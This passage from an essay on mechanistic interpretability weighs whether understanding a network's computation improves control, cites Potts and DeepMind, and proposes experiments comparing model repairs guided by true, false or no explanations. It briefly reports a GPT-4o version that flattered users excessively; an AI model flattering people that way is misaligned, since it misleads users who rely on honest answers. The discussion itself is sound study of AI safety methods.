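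Their programme also rests on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that successful networks learn, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism. They say that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if this is false. The DeepMind team has a similar suspicion, that people may be unable to understand the messy part of a network. The small XOR networks raise a different worry, because incompatible algorithms passed the same interchange tests. If that also happened in large networks under the strictest tests, there might be no single explanation to extract from the model.

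They agree with Nyrup and Robinson about the role of purpose more than their four conditions suggest. They concede that the best explanation depends on what its user already knows and wants to do. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a coarse account, while someone who has to guarantee its safety needs a precise one. It seems right that the user's purpose should determine which question an explanation answers and in how much detail, while whether the answer is true depends on the network.

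### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Gao and the DeepMind team disagree largely about an empirical question, whether understanding a network's computation improves control on new inputs. The results so far are mixed. Interpretable features mostly didn't improve classifiers' performance on unfamiliar data, but OpenAI's researchers used their circuit for nested lists to predict errors they hadn't yet seen.

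Potts, who thinks AI urgently needs deep causal theories, admitted in August 2025 that he had no success story in safety. He discussed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used the model's activations for either step. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing for now. He would still invest in interpretability, because he expects such tests to fail eventually.

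A direct experiment could compare groups of engineers repairing the same faulty model. One group would receive an account of the fault that had passed strict causal tests. Another would spend the same time and computing power on prompts, extra training and behavioural tests. A third would receive a plausible but false account, to show whether it matters that an explanation is true. Each group would write down where it expected its repair to fail, and outsiders would then test all the repairs on new kinds of input and on the next version of the model.

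Gao's third premise would gain support if the repairs based on the true account lasted longer or that group predicted its failures better. If the groups did equally well, the pragmatists could fairly say that understanding had added little in this case. The experiment would need many different faults, because understanding is unlikely to help much with a simple one like Gemini's confusion.

Researchers could test whether explanations carry over from one model to the next by using what they learned about one model to publish predictions about its successor before it exists. To judge whether full understanding is attainable, they could track how the resources needed to pass a strict test grow with the size of the network. If those resources grew much faster than the resources needed for training, that would support the DeepMind team's doubts, even if every small network could be explained.

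No such experiment can settle how to weigh a likely benefit in three years against a larger but less certain one in twenty, how much a scientific explanation is worth to people who will never use it, or what institutions owe to the people they make decisions about. If engineers turned out to repair credit models best without explanations, a bank could stop paying for explanations as a repair tool, but it would still owe a rejected applicant a true account of why it refused the loan.
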